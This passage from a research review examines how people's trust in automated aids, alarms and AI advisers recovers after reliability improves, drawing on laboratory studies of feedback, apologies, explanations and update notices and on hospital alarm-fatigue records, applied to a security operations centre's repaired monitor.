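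In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) ran the same six blocks with 80 online workers but gave them the true answer after every trial. Trust in the improving aid still stayed flat, which suggests that a lack of information was not the only obstacle. People who started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who started with one no better than a coin flip, even though the two aids had swapped reliability by the last block. Accuracy again followed the aid's reliability, but more weakly in the improving group, which may mean that a bad start made people less willing to use the aid's advice.

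| Experiment | Aid's reliability | Right answers shown? | Trust as the aid improved | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues, first | 50% to 100% | No | Fell | Accuracy rose |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, second | 70% to 100% | No | Rose, then levelled off | Accuracy stayed between 80% and 85% |
| Holland and colleagues | 50% to 100% | No | Flat | Accuracy and use of advice rose |
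| Holland and Neyedli | 50% to 100% | Yes, every trial | Flat | Accuracy rose |

Trust fell steadily in the original experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, but not in either follow-up. Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback kept trust stable in their follow-up. This is doubtful, because trust was also flat in the experiment by Holland and colleagues, which gave no feedback. Trust did not rise in any of the three experiments that began at 50%.

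The feedback result counts against the idea that people lacked the information to recover, but not decisively. Holland and Neyedli's statistical test seems to treat many of the repeated ratings from one person as if they came from different people. This makes a difference between the groups look more certain than it is and a gradual change within each person harder to detect. Online workers may also have been paying little attention. Holland and colleagues excluded 59 of their 139 recruits for doing barely better than chance on their first answers, and someone clicking through a survey tends to leave a slider where it was.

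The ratings may also have measured something other than a belief about reliability. The students studied by Strickland and colleagues, most of whom did learn from experience, estimated the chance that the next recommendation would be correct. "I can trust the automated system" is a vaguer statement. A person could know that the last 50 recommendations were right and still not trust an aid whose earlier recommendations were guesses.

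### How much of a change people notice

People have to notice a change in a system's reliability before it can restore their trust. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed how large a drop in reliability has to be before people report it. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid, whose errors were false alarms in some rounds and misses in others. After learning the aid's normal reliability, they checked its outputs one by one and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable. Its reliability either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points.

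A drop had to be about 10 percentage points for half of the participants to report a decline within 40 trials. Within 100 trials, a drop of 4.6 points was enough if the aid had started at 90%, and 2.5 points if it had started at 75%. But people also reported drops that had not happened. The fitted model implies that when the aid had not changed, a typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a decline within 100 trials if it started at 75%, and a 9% chance if it started at 90%. Some of the apparent sensitivity at 75% is therefore a greater tendency to report declines whether or not they happened.

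These participants were looking for a change and checking every output. The soil classifiers had neither advantage, and each step they needed to notice was 10 percentage points and lasted only 50 trials. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual reality experiment, likewise found that people's behaviour when observing changes in a robot's reliability differed from what the underlying probabilities would predict. Tan and colleagues studied only declines, and people may be slower to notice an improvement because a run of correct outputs is less striking than a run of errors.

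The change in the SOC is far larger. If the analyst opened ten alerts, the chance that at least two were real would be about 9% before the repair and about 99% after it. Anyone who opens ten alerts in a row should easily notice the improvement.

### One error against one success

Whether trust recovers over a mix of good and bad outcomes depends on how much each outcome changes it. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured these changes trial by trial in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. In their study, 75 people viewed a series of images and later tried to recognise them in 40 trials with an automated aid. On each trial, participants gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and rated their trust. The aid's errors were wrong recommendations.

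Failures lowered trust more than successes raised it. A failure lowered trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong, and a success raised it more when the person's own first answer had been wrong. If this holds for alerts, a true alert about something the analyst would have missed should restore more trust than one that confirms what they already knew.

People who began the experiment generally more inclined to trust ended it with more trust in the aid, at any given level of reliability. Some analysts may therefore need much less evidence than others before they trust alerts again.

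The asymmetry has a simple consequence for recovery. Suppose that each success raises trust by one point and each failure lowers it by k points. If a share p of outcomes are successes, trust rises on average only when p is greater than k(1 − p), which means

p > k / (k + 1)

For trust to grow, the system must be right more than 67% of the time if a failure counts twice as much as a success, and more than 75% of the time if it counts three times as much. The apparent threshold of 70% would fit a failure that counts about 2.3 times as much. On this reasoning, trust in the SOC analyst's repaired monitor would continue to fall, because half of its alerts are still false and k is greater than 1. The reasoning is crude, since in a model like Guo and Yang's trust would settle at some level instead of falling forever. But it shows how a large improvement could fail to produce any recovery.

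These were errors of advice, and there is less evidence about single false alarms. *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019) examined how people's trust changed within ten seconds of a false alarm in an automated car. Trust fell after 25.2% of false alarms, rose after 18.5%, and did not change after the remaining majority. The reported counts imply about 150 false alarms, with 38 falls and 28 rises. A difference of ten is small enough to be chance, so this is weak evidence that false alarms lowered trust on balance.

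False alarms late in the drive changed trust more often than early ones. Trust fell after 28.0% of the late ones and rose after 22.7%, compared with 22.4% and 14.5% of the early ones. The rises are odd, but perhaps some drivers were reassured that the system was working, or were reacting to something else on the road. Missing alarms seem to have been worse for trust, which fell at some point after 67% of the events in which the alarm did not sound, compared with 51% of those in which it did.

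A driver loses a second or two to a false alarm, while an analyst may lose twenty minutes. That difference alone could make false alerts much more harmful in a SOC than they were in the car, particularly when there are dozens a day.

### Early and late errors

If early errors did lasting damage, a monitor that performed badly in its first year would be unlikely to regain trust. Earlier studies disagree about whether early or late failures are worse, and Ebinger and colleagues have a good explanation. One study measured trust only after the task and found that late failures were worse. Another added up the changes in trust during the task and found that early failures were worse. Suppose that every failure causes the same drop in trust, followed by the same slow recovery. People who saw a late failure would answer a final questionnaire before their trust had recovered. A running total would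 include the whole recovery after an early failure but only the beginning of it after a late one. Both studies could then find an effect of timing where there was none.

Ebinger and colleagues avoided this by comparing each driver's trust just before and just after the first swerve. Trust dropped by an average of 31% after an early swerve and 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

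Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, studied false positives specifically. They asked 364 people to imagine they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children from harmful images on social media. Each person saw an AI classifier judge 14 images. For most people, the classifier flagged one harmless image as dangerous, and that image came first, last or at a random point. Some people saw a serious mistake and others a minor one, while a comparison group saw no mistakes.

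Freel and colleagues found that the timing and severity of errors influenced trust, as did accuracy, and that the order of outputs mattered especially in the social media setting, where less was at stake. They warn that a designer could raise trust by arranging for a sequence to end with correct outputs. But participants rated their trust only once, after the last image. By then, those whose classifier failed on the first image had seen 13 correct judgements since the failure, while those whose classifier failed on the last had seen none. An effect of timing in this design may simply be trust recovering over a few minutes.

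Even so, first impressions do seem to matter when they consist of more than one error. Holland and Neyedli's participants stuck with an aid that began well. *The dynamics of trust and reliance in human-AI interactions*, a thesis from Eindhoven University of Technology, found that some initial experiences can lead people to rely on a system too much or too little for a while. It also found that trust and reliance changed in different ways over time, and that people became more tolerant of errors as they got to know an AI system. This tolerance allowed trust to recover, though not always when it should have.

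### From advice to alerts

Very few experiments raise the precision of an alert midway. The closest is *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), in which 70 students searched sonar images for naval mines with the help of a system that drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. Half of the images contained a mine. In one block of 100 images, the system raised 12 false alarms and missed 5 mines. In another, it raised 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines. The researchers set the error counts so that the system was right on 83% of images in both blocks.

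The system improved only for the students who had the block with more false alarms first, and the improvement was small. Precision rose from 79% (45 true alerts out of 57) to 87% (39 out of 45), but the system also missed six more mines. Trust did not differ between the two blocks. Knocton and colleagues averaged over both orders, so this result doesn't show how trust changed among the students whose alerts got better. They also didn't tell students during these blocks whether their answers were right. Half of the students learned the false-alarm rate in advance, and they trusted the system more.

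There was no sign of a cry-wolf effect either. Students who had not been told the rate were more inclined to report a mine when the system raised more false alarms, which suggests they were following it. Since 79% of its alerts were correct, they had little reason to ignore it. The experiment therefore can't show how people recover from ignoring alerts, because nobody had started to ignore them.

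Of these findings, the 70% threshold transfers least well to alerts, because it comes from tasks with two equally likely answers. In the soil task, an aid that is right half of the time carries no information, and people were correct to ignore it. But when real events are rare, an alert with a precision of 50% is informative. The threshold is therefore a poor guide for an employer deciding when a monitor is accurate enough to use.

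The quick recoveries in the plant and the car are also poor guides to how long an analyst would take to regain trust, because operators and drivers kept seeing what the automation did whether they trusted it or not. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* describes an experiment that even forced people to use a robot's autonomy, which kept their attention on how well it performed. The laboratory figures are best treated as estimates of how quickly trust recovers in someone who has to open every alert.

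The gap between ratings and behaviour is more likely to carry over, because it appeared with different tasks and measures. Drivers stopped watching the road before their trust had recovered, and the soil classifiers used a better aid more even though their ratings did not change. A SOC that relied on a questionnaire after a repair might conclude that the repair had failed when analysts were already opening more alerts. The pasteurisation plant is a partial exception, since trust predicted use well there, but only when combined with self-confidence and each operator's general attitude.

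The bad periods in these experiments were also very short. The participants who started with a coin-flip aid used it for 50 trials, which is about one day's alerts for the analyst, and most of the experiments took less than an hour. None of the participants had to justify to a manager the time they had spent on a false alert. They were students, online workers and volunteer drivers, and hardly any of them had used the system before or would use it again. If trust can fail to return after 50 bad recommendations about coloured squares, a year of false alerts could plausibly do more harm. But an analyst has months to notice an improvement, while the participants who classified soil had only 250 trials.

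## Experiments in which something is said or shown to restore trust

An engineer who has repaired a monitor can announce the repair rather than wait for analysts to notice it. The engineer can also show the evidence behind each alert, or add a message in which the monitor apologises for its past errors. Researchers have tested versions of all three, but only a few of the experiments used alarms. Most used robots and AI advisers, whose errors were usually bad advice or missed dangers.

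### Telling people that false alarms will be rare

In *Reversal of the Cry-Wolf Effect*, Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) tested two ways to undo the cry-wolf effect, with three groups of 20 students. Telling students that false alarms would be rarer than they really were raised the share of alarms they answered. Making the alarms more urgent shortened response times.

The first result fits the probability matching reported in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. Anything, including hearsay, that changes the share of alarms people believe to be true should change how many they answer. A sentence from someone credible might produce in a few seconds the same change that took the counting analyst 348 inspected alerts.

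But in this case the sentence was false, and the students became more responsive to alarms that were no better than before. The result is still useful to engineers who would not mislead users, because it shows that people act on what they hear about a monitor as well as on what they have seen it do. It is weaker evidence of how long the effect would last if weeks of experience contradicted what people had heard.

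Faster responses help, since false alarms can do much of their harm by slowing responses. But making an alert more urgent doesn't make it more likely to be true, and a SOC that makes every alert urgent can no longer use urgency to mark the few that matter most.

### Showing what is behind an alert

People can also judge alarms for themselves if they can see the underlying data. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people in total. Participants did a quality-control task with an alarm system, alongside one or two other tasks. The precision of the alarms ranged from 10% to 90% across groups.

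In the first experiment, as in Wiczorek and Manzey's, participants could not check an alarm before responding. When precision was 50% or less, most of them left a significant number of alarms unanswered. In the second experiment, participants could check the raw data behind an alarm, but doing so took time away from another task. Having this option greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect.

Being able to check an alert helps because it adds a third choice besides responding and ignoring. Suppose the only possible response to a security alert was to cut a server off from the network. With a precision of 10%, nine out of ten responses would interrupt someone's work for nothing, and ignoring most alerts would be reasonable. If the analyst can first spend thirty seconds looking at the server's log, a 10% chance of an intrusion is well worth checking. Checking also avoids the observation trap, since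 each check reveals whether the alarm was true.

The benefit remained in the third experiment, which made the checks more laborious, but adding another task in the fourth did affect it. Manzey and colleagues had expected the extra workload to make people check less and ignore more of the low-precision alarms. Workload may explain why analysts in a SOC ignore alerts even though they can nearly always check them. They check an alert by opening it, which competes with everything else in the queue.

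Being able to check alarms may also change who stops responding altogether. Manzey and colleagues describe a review by Bliss of his own experiments, in which the precision of the alarms was between 50% and 75%. When participants could check alarms, at most 12% of them answered either every alarm or none. When they could not, up to 52% did. An easy check may be most valuable for people who would otherwise answer no alarms. Precision did not change during any of the four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, so these experiments show how checking limits the damage from false alarms, but recovery from that damage can only be inferred.

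Another option is to state how likely each alert is to be true. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated led to a large penalty if they froze. People complied less with advice that produced more false alarms. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no clear difference, but adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance and the quality of decisions.

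Showing the probability that each alert is true can help even when the monitor's overall precision stays the same. Suppose that 5 of every 100 alerts are true, that checking one costs $10, and that catching an intrusion avoids a $100 loss. Checking all 100 costs $1,000 and saves $500, so the analyst sensibly checks none. Now suppose that the monitor can sort the alerts into 10 with a 40% chance of being true and 90 with a chance of about 1%. Checking only the first 10 costs $100 and catches four of the five intrusions, avoiding $400 in losses, so the analyst has good reason to respond to those alerts again.

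This works only if the stated probabilities are accurate, and the analyst can check this only by opening some alerts from both groups. A summary of outcomes would help. Wiczorek and Meyer point out that people in many real jobs get only summarised feedback after the fact. Few alarm experiments have used such feedback.

### Apologies, denials and update notices

Most research on trust repair tests messages that a machine gives after making a mistake. Apologies have had mixed results. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it did not, and one in which it reduced trust further.

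The experiment most like the story of the repaired monitor is by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*. They asked 300 people to judge whether a simulated AI had identified images correctly. Half saw shapes and half saw animals. Some images were familiar, such as a circle or a cat, and others were not, such as an invented shape called a "scleratice" or a wild goat called a markhor. Participants therefore knew the right answer about half the time.

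The AI identified 80% of the first ten images correctly, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, a fifth of participants saw no message, and the rest read an apology from the AI, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better or a notice that its underlying model had been updated. Everyone rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each set of ten.

Average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals during the bad period. When the AI improved again, people who had seen no message regained only part of the trust they had lost. The table compares the other groups' final trust with theirs. Its figures are calculated from the pairwise differences that Pareek and colleagues report, which adjust for each person's earlier trust.

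| Message before the last ten images | Shapes: final trust compared with no message | Animals: final trust compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The update notice raised trust by about as much as the bad period had lowered it. Together with the partial recovery that happened anyway, this brought trust above its starting level. The apology clearly did better than the denial, but its advantage over silence was smaller and less certain, with only 30 people per message in each task.

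Participants' comments suggest why the notices had different effects. Some thought that a machine could not sincerely promise anything, or assumed that it had already been doing its best. Some found the denial deceptive because they had seen the errors themselves. Pareek and colleagues think the update notice worked partly because it implied that a faulty model had caused the errors and indicated that someone had dealt with the problem. This is encouraging for the engineer in the SOC, who can truthfully say the same about the detection rules.

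People in the experiment also judged answers they couldn't verify partly by the ones they could. When the AI had just identified a familiar image correctly, the odds that people would accept its next answer about an unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high. An analyst may likewise judge a monitor's subtle alerts by its obvious ones. If so, removing a few obviously false alerts, such as those triggered by the nightly backup, could improve the response to unrelated alerts, whether or not those alerts have improved.

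Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested an apology after a single, more dangerous error. Participants watched first-person videos of two house searches in which a small drone flew ahead and reported whether each floor was safe. On the second floor, it gave the all-clear, but the participant then met a thief or a smoking bomb. This was a miss, so in real use it would mainly threaten reliance. For half of the participants, the drone then explained that a sensor had failed and said it was sorry.

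Among 64 civilians, average trust on a six-point scale fell from 4.45 to 2.73 after the error, then rose to 3.29, recovering about a third of the loss. Trust rose by 0.80 points with the apology and by 0.34 without it. Among 65 soldiers, trust fell from 4.19 to 2.71 and rose to 3.43, but the apology made no clear difference. Some soldiers said afterwards that admitting a mistake was normal in the army, but saying "I am sorry" was not. This could plausibly explain why the groups differed. However, Kox and colleagues analysed the groups separately, and both were small, so the apology's effect may be the same size in both even though it was clear only among civilians.

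Participants gave their last trust rating just after the drone's third report, before learning whether it was right. Their trust therefore rose without new evidence that the drone had improved. Kox and colleagues suggest that a short period in which nothing went wrong may have been enough to reassure people.

In one of the two searches, the drone also stated how certain it was, for example by giving the all-clear with 70% certainty. This reduced the error's effect on civilians' trust, which was 0.43 points higher just afterwards than when the drone had expressed no doubt. Similar statements of uncertainty would suit the SOC, because the engineer can give them before the next false alert arrives.

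Trust is harder to restore when a machine keeps failing. In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), a robot repeatedly let down its human co-workers and tried to make amends each time. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) reports that, among the 240 participants, no repair strategy fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after three mistakes. Esterwood adds in *Robot*, a news release from the University of Michigan School of Information, that a robot that has learned from its mistakes may never get the opportunity to do better, which is another case of the observation trap, this time after an attempt at repair.

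### Explanations and continued use

Explanations have a better record than apologies in some recent experiments. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, followed 294 people through three rounds of simulated financial advice from an AI. One error substantially reduced trust. An explanation afterwards restored it, with some evidence that trust ended up higher than before the error. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation. If the same holds for security analysts, those with more expertise may lose more trust in a bad monitor but also regain more after a good explanation of what was wrong with it.

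Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, had 357 people use a shopping chatbot that misunderstood a request or failed to understand it at all. Trust was higher when the chatbot apologised, explained its mistake or offered alternatives than when it did nothing. Asking the customer to help identify the error had no clear benefit. Overall, humanlike responses and technical ones did about equally well.

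The same researchers ran a follow-up with 261 people. According to TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, both kinds of response restored trust ratings to a similar degree, but people were significantly more likely to keep using a chatbot that had explained itself. Measuring only ratings would have missed this difference in behaviour.

*Apologizing artificial intelligence* (2026), as summarised in the consultancy OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, found that a simple apology from an AI restored neither trust nor reliance on its advice. People estimated weights or rated attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert, who gave several accurate estimates and then made a conspicuous error. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved their estimates towards the advice, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it). After an error and an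 apology, reliance fell by 0.45 for the AI and by 0.34 for the human. Confidence in the advice showed no such difference.

An apology that named a cause restored more trust in the AI, but only when people were estimating weights. Blaming the information fed into the AI worked better than blaming the tool's own limitations. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* tested apologies in an investment game with 193 participants. As Pareek and colleagues describe the result, blaming outside causes worked better for an agent that seemed like a machine, but accepting blame worked better for one that seemed human. A security monitor has no face or name, so this result suggests that a message blaming a faulty data feed should work better than one accepting blame. However, nobody in these experiments was judging the same system every working day, and analysts are well placed to know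 whether the data feed was really at fault.

### Why the results disagree

Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, argue that trust repair is a form of persuasion and that people can be persuaded by two routes, an idea they take from the elaboration likelihood model, Petty and Cacioppo's 1980s theory of attitude change. On the central route, a person thinks through the information in a message, while on the peripheral route they respond to simple cues, such as an expression of regret, without much thought.

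In the SOC, a message suited to the central route might be an explanation that one rule had been flagging the nightly backup as data theft and that the engineer has now excluded the backup server. A message suited to the peripheral route might be "We are sorry about all the false alerts." Pak and Rovira predict that trust regained by the central route will last and grow stronger when the message is repeated, while trust regained by the peripheral route will fade quickly and repeated apologies will lose their effect. The central route requires time, ability and motivation, so busy people are more likely to take the peripheral one even when the message is informative.

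If this is right, the ranking of two messages can depend on when researchers measure trust. Suppose an apology raises trust by 0.8 points at first and this effect halves every five trials, while an explanation raises trust by 0.4 points permanently. On a questionnaire given immediately after the message, the apology would appear twice as effective. After five trials the two effects would be equal, and after 15 the explanation would still add 0.4 points while the apology would add only 0.1.

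Pak and Rovira use this reasoning to reinterpret an experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner in which a robot guided people through a virtual emergency evacuation. An apology or a promise just after the robot's mistake had no effect by the end of the experiment, but the same messages worked when the robot gave them later. Robinette and colleagues were not certain why timing mattered. Pak and Rovira point out that the later messages came closer to the final measurement, so their effect had less time to fade. Or a message may work best just before a person has to decide whether to follow the robot.

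Pak and Rovira's theory can be made to fit results that seem to contradict it. In an experiment by Kohn and colleagues on self-driving cars, a simple apology helped and an explanation did not. Pak and Rovira classify that explanation as highly informative, then suggest that it may have failed because it lacked real detail. They admit that their interpretations of individual studies are highly speculative, since those studies differed in many ways at once and rarely measured how closely people attended to the messages. Their prediction about lasting effects is largely untested because the experiments were short. The videos used by Kox and colleagues lasted about five minutes in total, and Pareek's participants typically finished in 14 minutes.

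The number of mistakes may matter less than whether they continue after the message. Pareek's participants saw the AI make eight errors in ten trials, at least three of them on images they could judge for themselves, but one update notice still restored their trust. The AI then performed well. In the other experiment, the robot co-worker made more mistakes after the first attempts at repair, so people had good reason to think the earlier messages were empty. One of Pareek's participants forgave the AI after its apology but lost trust again when it failed to recognise a cow.

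This is a problem for the repaired monitor, because half of its alerts are still false. If the engineer announces only that the rules have been fixed, the analyst will probably get a false alert among the first two or three, and it will look like a broken promise. A notice that also says about half of the alerts will still be false would tell the analyst to expect this.

In a laboratory study, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that a robot's failures of competence mainly reduced trust in its performance, while failures of integrity mainly reduced trust in its morals. After either kind of failure, denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation. A false alert is normally a failure of competence, which suits an explanation and a technical fix. But analysts might see it as closer to a failure of integrity if they suspect that a vendor chose to flood them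 with alerts to avoid blame for a miss.

The experiments on apologies and notices described here involved misidentified images, bad financial advice, chatbot misunderstandings and an undetected bomb, but none used a monitor that kept raising false alarms. A false alert is less frightening than an undetected bomb, but it takes up people's time. An apology can't undo that, and a long one in every alert would take up more. The findings on checking and on stated probabilities apply more directly to alerts, because they come from tasks in which people decided whether to respond to a warning.

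### When repair becomes deception

A message can raise trust without improving the monitor. If people had already judged the monitor's precision correctly, the result is overtrust, even if everything in the message is true. An apology is the clearest example, because it may be accurate about the past and still lead people to expect an improvement that nobody has made.

The false statement in the experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller shows why an employer might be tempted to exaggerate the precision of alarms. If missing a real alarm does enough harm, people should answer every alarm, even when many are false. A probability matcher, who answers alarms about as often as they are true, won't do so. Exaggerating the alarms' precision will bring that person's behaviour closer to the ideal but make their beliefs less accurate. An employer who wants analysts to open more alerts can instead give them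 a true reason to do so, by explaining the harm a missed intrusion would do or by making alerts easier to check.

Pareek's update notice is harder to classify. The AI was simulated, so nobody had updated a model, but its accuracy did rise from 20% to 80%, and participants were right to trust it more. But they ended up trusting it more than they had at first, when it was equally accurate. Either their original trust was too low or the notice made it too high, and a seven-point scale can't show which. Because the AI improved for every participant, the experiment also can't show how long a notice would keep trust high if accuracy hadn't improved.

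According to OwnYourAI's summary, *Apologizing artificial intelligence* allows that an apology blaming outside causes for an internal fault might sometimes be acceptable, for example to keep people calm while they use a navigation aid in a dangerous situation. That argument has some force in a brief emergency, when people have no time to examine the cause and may never use the system again. It is much weaker in a SOC, where analysts use the same monitor for years and investigate causes as part of their job. Kox and colleagues also warn that trust based on humanlike qualities, instead of experience with the system, can be misplaced and compromise safety.

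If analysts were falsely told that precision had risen from 5% to 50%, those who open alerts would soon find out. Suppose an analyst gives the claim an even chance of being true. An alert has a 50% chance of being false if the claim is true and a 95% chance if nothing has changed, so each false alert nearly halves the odds that the claim is true. Five false alerts in a row, which an unchanged monitor would produce 77% of the time, would lower the probability that the claim is true from 50% to about 4%.

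The greater harm comes later, when the engineer repairs the monitor and truthfully says so. If the analyst now gives such announcements only a 10% chance of being true, the expected precision is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.5%, just below the 10% at which a $10 check pays for itself. An analyst who had never been misled and gave the announcement a 50% chance of being true would expect 27.5% and start opening alerts. The misled analyst has reason to leave them unopened, and so may never learn that this announcement was true.

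## Hospital, air traffic and weather warnings: records from real use

Nurses and air traffic controllers work with the same monitors for years, and a slow response to a real alert can kill someone. Records of their work therefore cover long periods of frequent false alerts with real stakes, which laboratory experiments lack. Most of these records come from monitors that never improved, so they can show how false alerts affect people but not how people recover. Cases in which a hospital reduced its alarms, retired some of its alerts or replaced a whole system are more informative.

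### How nurses answer alarms

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for a total of 210 hours, using up to six cameras in a patient's room. When an alarm sounded with no clinician present, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a door or window.

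The researchers called an alarm valid if it correctly described the patient's condition, and actionable if it also called for treatment or a consultation. They used these terms instead of "true" and "false" because an alarm can be correct and still not matter. In intensive care, 76% of alarms about patients' conditions were valid but only 13% were actionable. On a general ward, the figures were 39% and 1%. Removing every invalid alarm from that intensive care unit would raise the actionable share only from 13% to 17%, a change the nurses might not notice.

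Nurses generally took longer to answer an alarm when the same patient's monitor had recently raised many non-actionable ones. The table shows how many minutes passed before they had answered half and three quarters of the potentially critical alarms.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered | Intensive care: three quarters answered | Ward: half answered | Ward: three quarters answered |
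|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

On the ward, the slowest responses became much slower, though the typical response did not slow steadily. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms, a quarter of potentially critical alarms went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer. The bottom row is based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

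The delay looks like the cry-wolf effect, but a nurse whose patient has set off 80 alarms in two hours may simply be busy. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. If recent alarms did cause the delay, it should have shrunk once a spell of frequent alarms ended, which would be a kind of recovery within hours, but the study did not look at quieter spells separately.

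The group's next study was large enough to make such adjustments. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that it covered 38 nurses, 100 patients and 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. This time, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response times, but workload did. Nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes to respond, and those with more than two took 10.6 minutes.

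That result weakens the first study but doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect. When only one alarm in 235 needs action, every nurse on the unit has probably learned to expect very little from alarms, and another fifty useless ones in an afternoon would hardly change that. A slow effect of this kind would show up as a difference between new and experienced nurses, and nurses with less than a year's experience did respond faster, in 4.4 minutes compared with 8.8 for the rest. But new nurses may also respond faster because they are less sure which alarms they can safely ignore.

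In their first study, Bonafide and colleagues suspected that a nurse who had just rescued a patient would answer that patient's later alarms faster, but they had recorded too few emergencies to find out. In the follow-up, the response time was 5.5 minutes if an earlier alarm had required intervention and 10.7 minutes if none had. So a true alarm may do much to restore the response. But the nurse may have become more worried about the patient without trusting the monitor more, and a child who has had one emergency is more likely to have another. If trust in the monitor had recovered, the nurse should also have answered other patients' alarms faster, but these figures don't show whether that happened.

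Slow responses were not necessarily dangerous. CHOP Research Institute's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, a summary from the hospital where the filming took place, reports that nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average. They seem to have guessed which alarms mattered from the type of alarm and what they knew of the patient. Healio reports response times of 1.2 minutes for alarms about lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for others. On a unit like this, better monitors could hardly speed up the most important responses. The average response time over all alarms might still fall, but only because nurses were hurrying to alarms they had been right to leave, or because the monitors no longer raised those alarms.

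### Cutting the number of alarms

*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes a 20-bed intensive care unit for transplant and heart patients that did roughly what the engineer did in the SOC. In July 2014, the unit changed the default settings on its cardiac monitors, told staff by email and in meetings, and gave every nurse extra training. Alarms fell by about a third, from 88 to 59 per patient per day.

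Twenty-four of the unit's 39 nurses completed a questionnaire before and after. All 24 agreed at first that nuisance alarms were frequent, and 18 still agreed afterward. The number who said such alarms reduce trust rose from 21 to 22, and the number who said staff respond quickly rose from 13 to 15. Sowan and colleagues counted a change as meaningful only if at least eight nurses changed their answer, and no item reached that level.

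This result is weak evidence that trust failed to recover. The second questionnaire went out after about two weeks of training, when nurses had little experience with the new settings. The trust item was a general statement that nuisance alarms reduce trust, so a nurse whose own trust had fully returned could still agree with it. The unit had also moved to a new building and received new monitors and phones that April.

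The bigger problem is that nobody measured precision, and it may not have improved much. Most of the reduction came from switching off alarms for minor irregularities in the heartbeat. Blood pressure alarms, the largest group, stayed at about 28,000 in ten weeks, so their share of recorded alarms rose from 43% to 57%. Alarms for asystole (a stopped heart) rose from 323 to 565. Sowan and colleagues suggest that some of these came from patients with temporary pacemakers whose monitors had the wrong setting. If so, nurses were getting fewer minor alarms but more false alarms for asystole.

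The unit certainly reduced the number of alarms, which people easily confuse with raising precision because removing false alarms does both. Suppose a nurse receives 100 alarms in a shift, five of them actionable, and each takes three minutes to check, or five hours in total. If the hospital removes 90 of the false alarms, the nurse can check the remaining ten in half an hour, and half of them are actionable. A nurse who now answers every alarm may have learned that the alarms are better, or may always have thought every alarm deserved a look and now has time to check them all.

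Now suppose that the hospital keeps the same monitors but gives the nurse half as many patients. The alarms fall to 50, but their precision is still 5%. Responses would probably improve here too, for reasons unrelated to trust. In the follow-up study, the difference between nurses with one patient and nurses with more than two suggests this effect could be large. Researchers have to vary precision and volume separately to tell the two explanations apart.

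How a unit cuts its alarms also affects precision. The neonatal unit in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* changed its alarm limits, tried a more sensitive probe and made the monitors wait longer before sounding. Low-oxygen alarms that stopped by themselves fell by 64%, without harm to patients. A delay mainly removes alarms for problems that would have passed anyway, so it should raise precision as well as reduce the number of alarms, whereas switching off a whole type of alarm removes its true alarms along with its false ones.

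Even when a unit improves its alarms, researchers may struggle to get a baseline unaffected by earlier changes. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes a medical intensive care unit that had been reducing alarms for years before the test began. The unit silenced one group of heartbeat alarms in 2014. In 2016 it lowered the oxygen level that set off an alarm from 90% to 88% and lengthened the delay from 10 to 15 seconds. A questionnaire given at the start of such a test might measure nurses' trust while it is still recovering after earlier changes.

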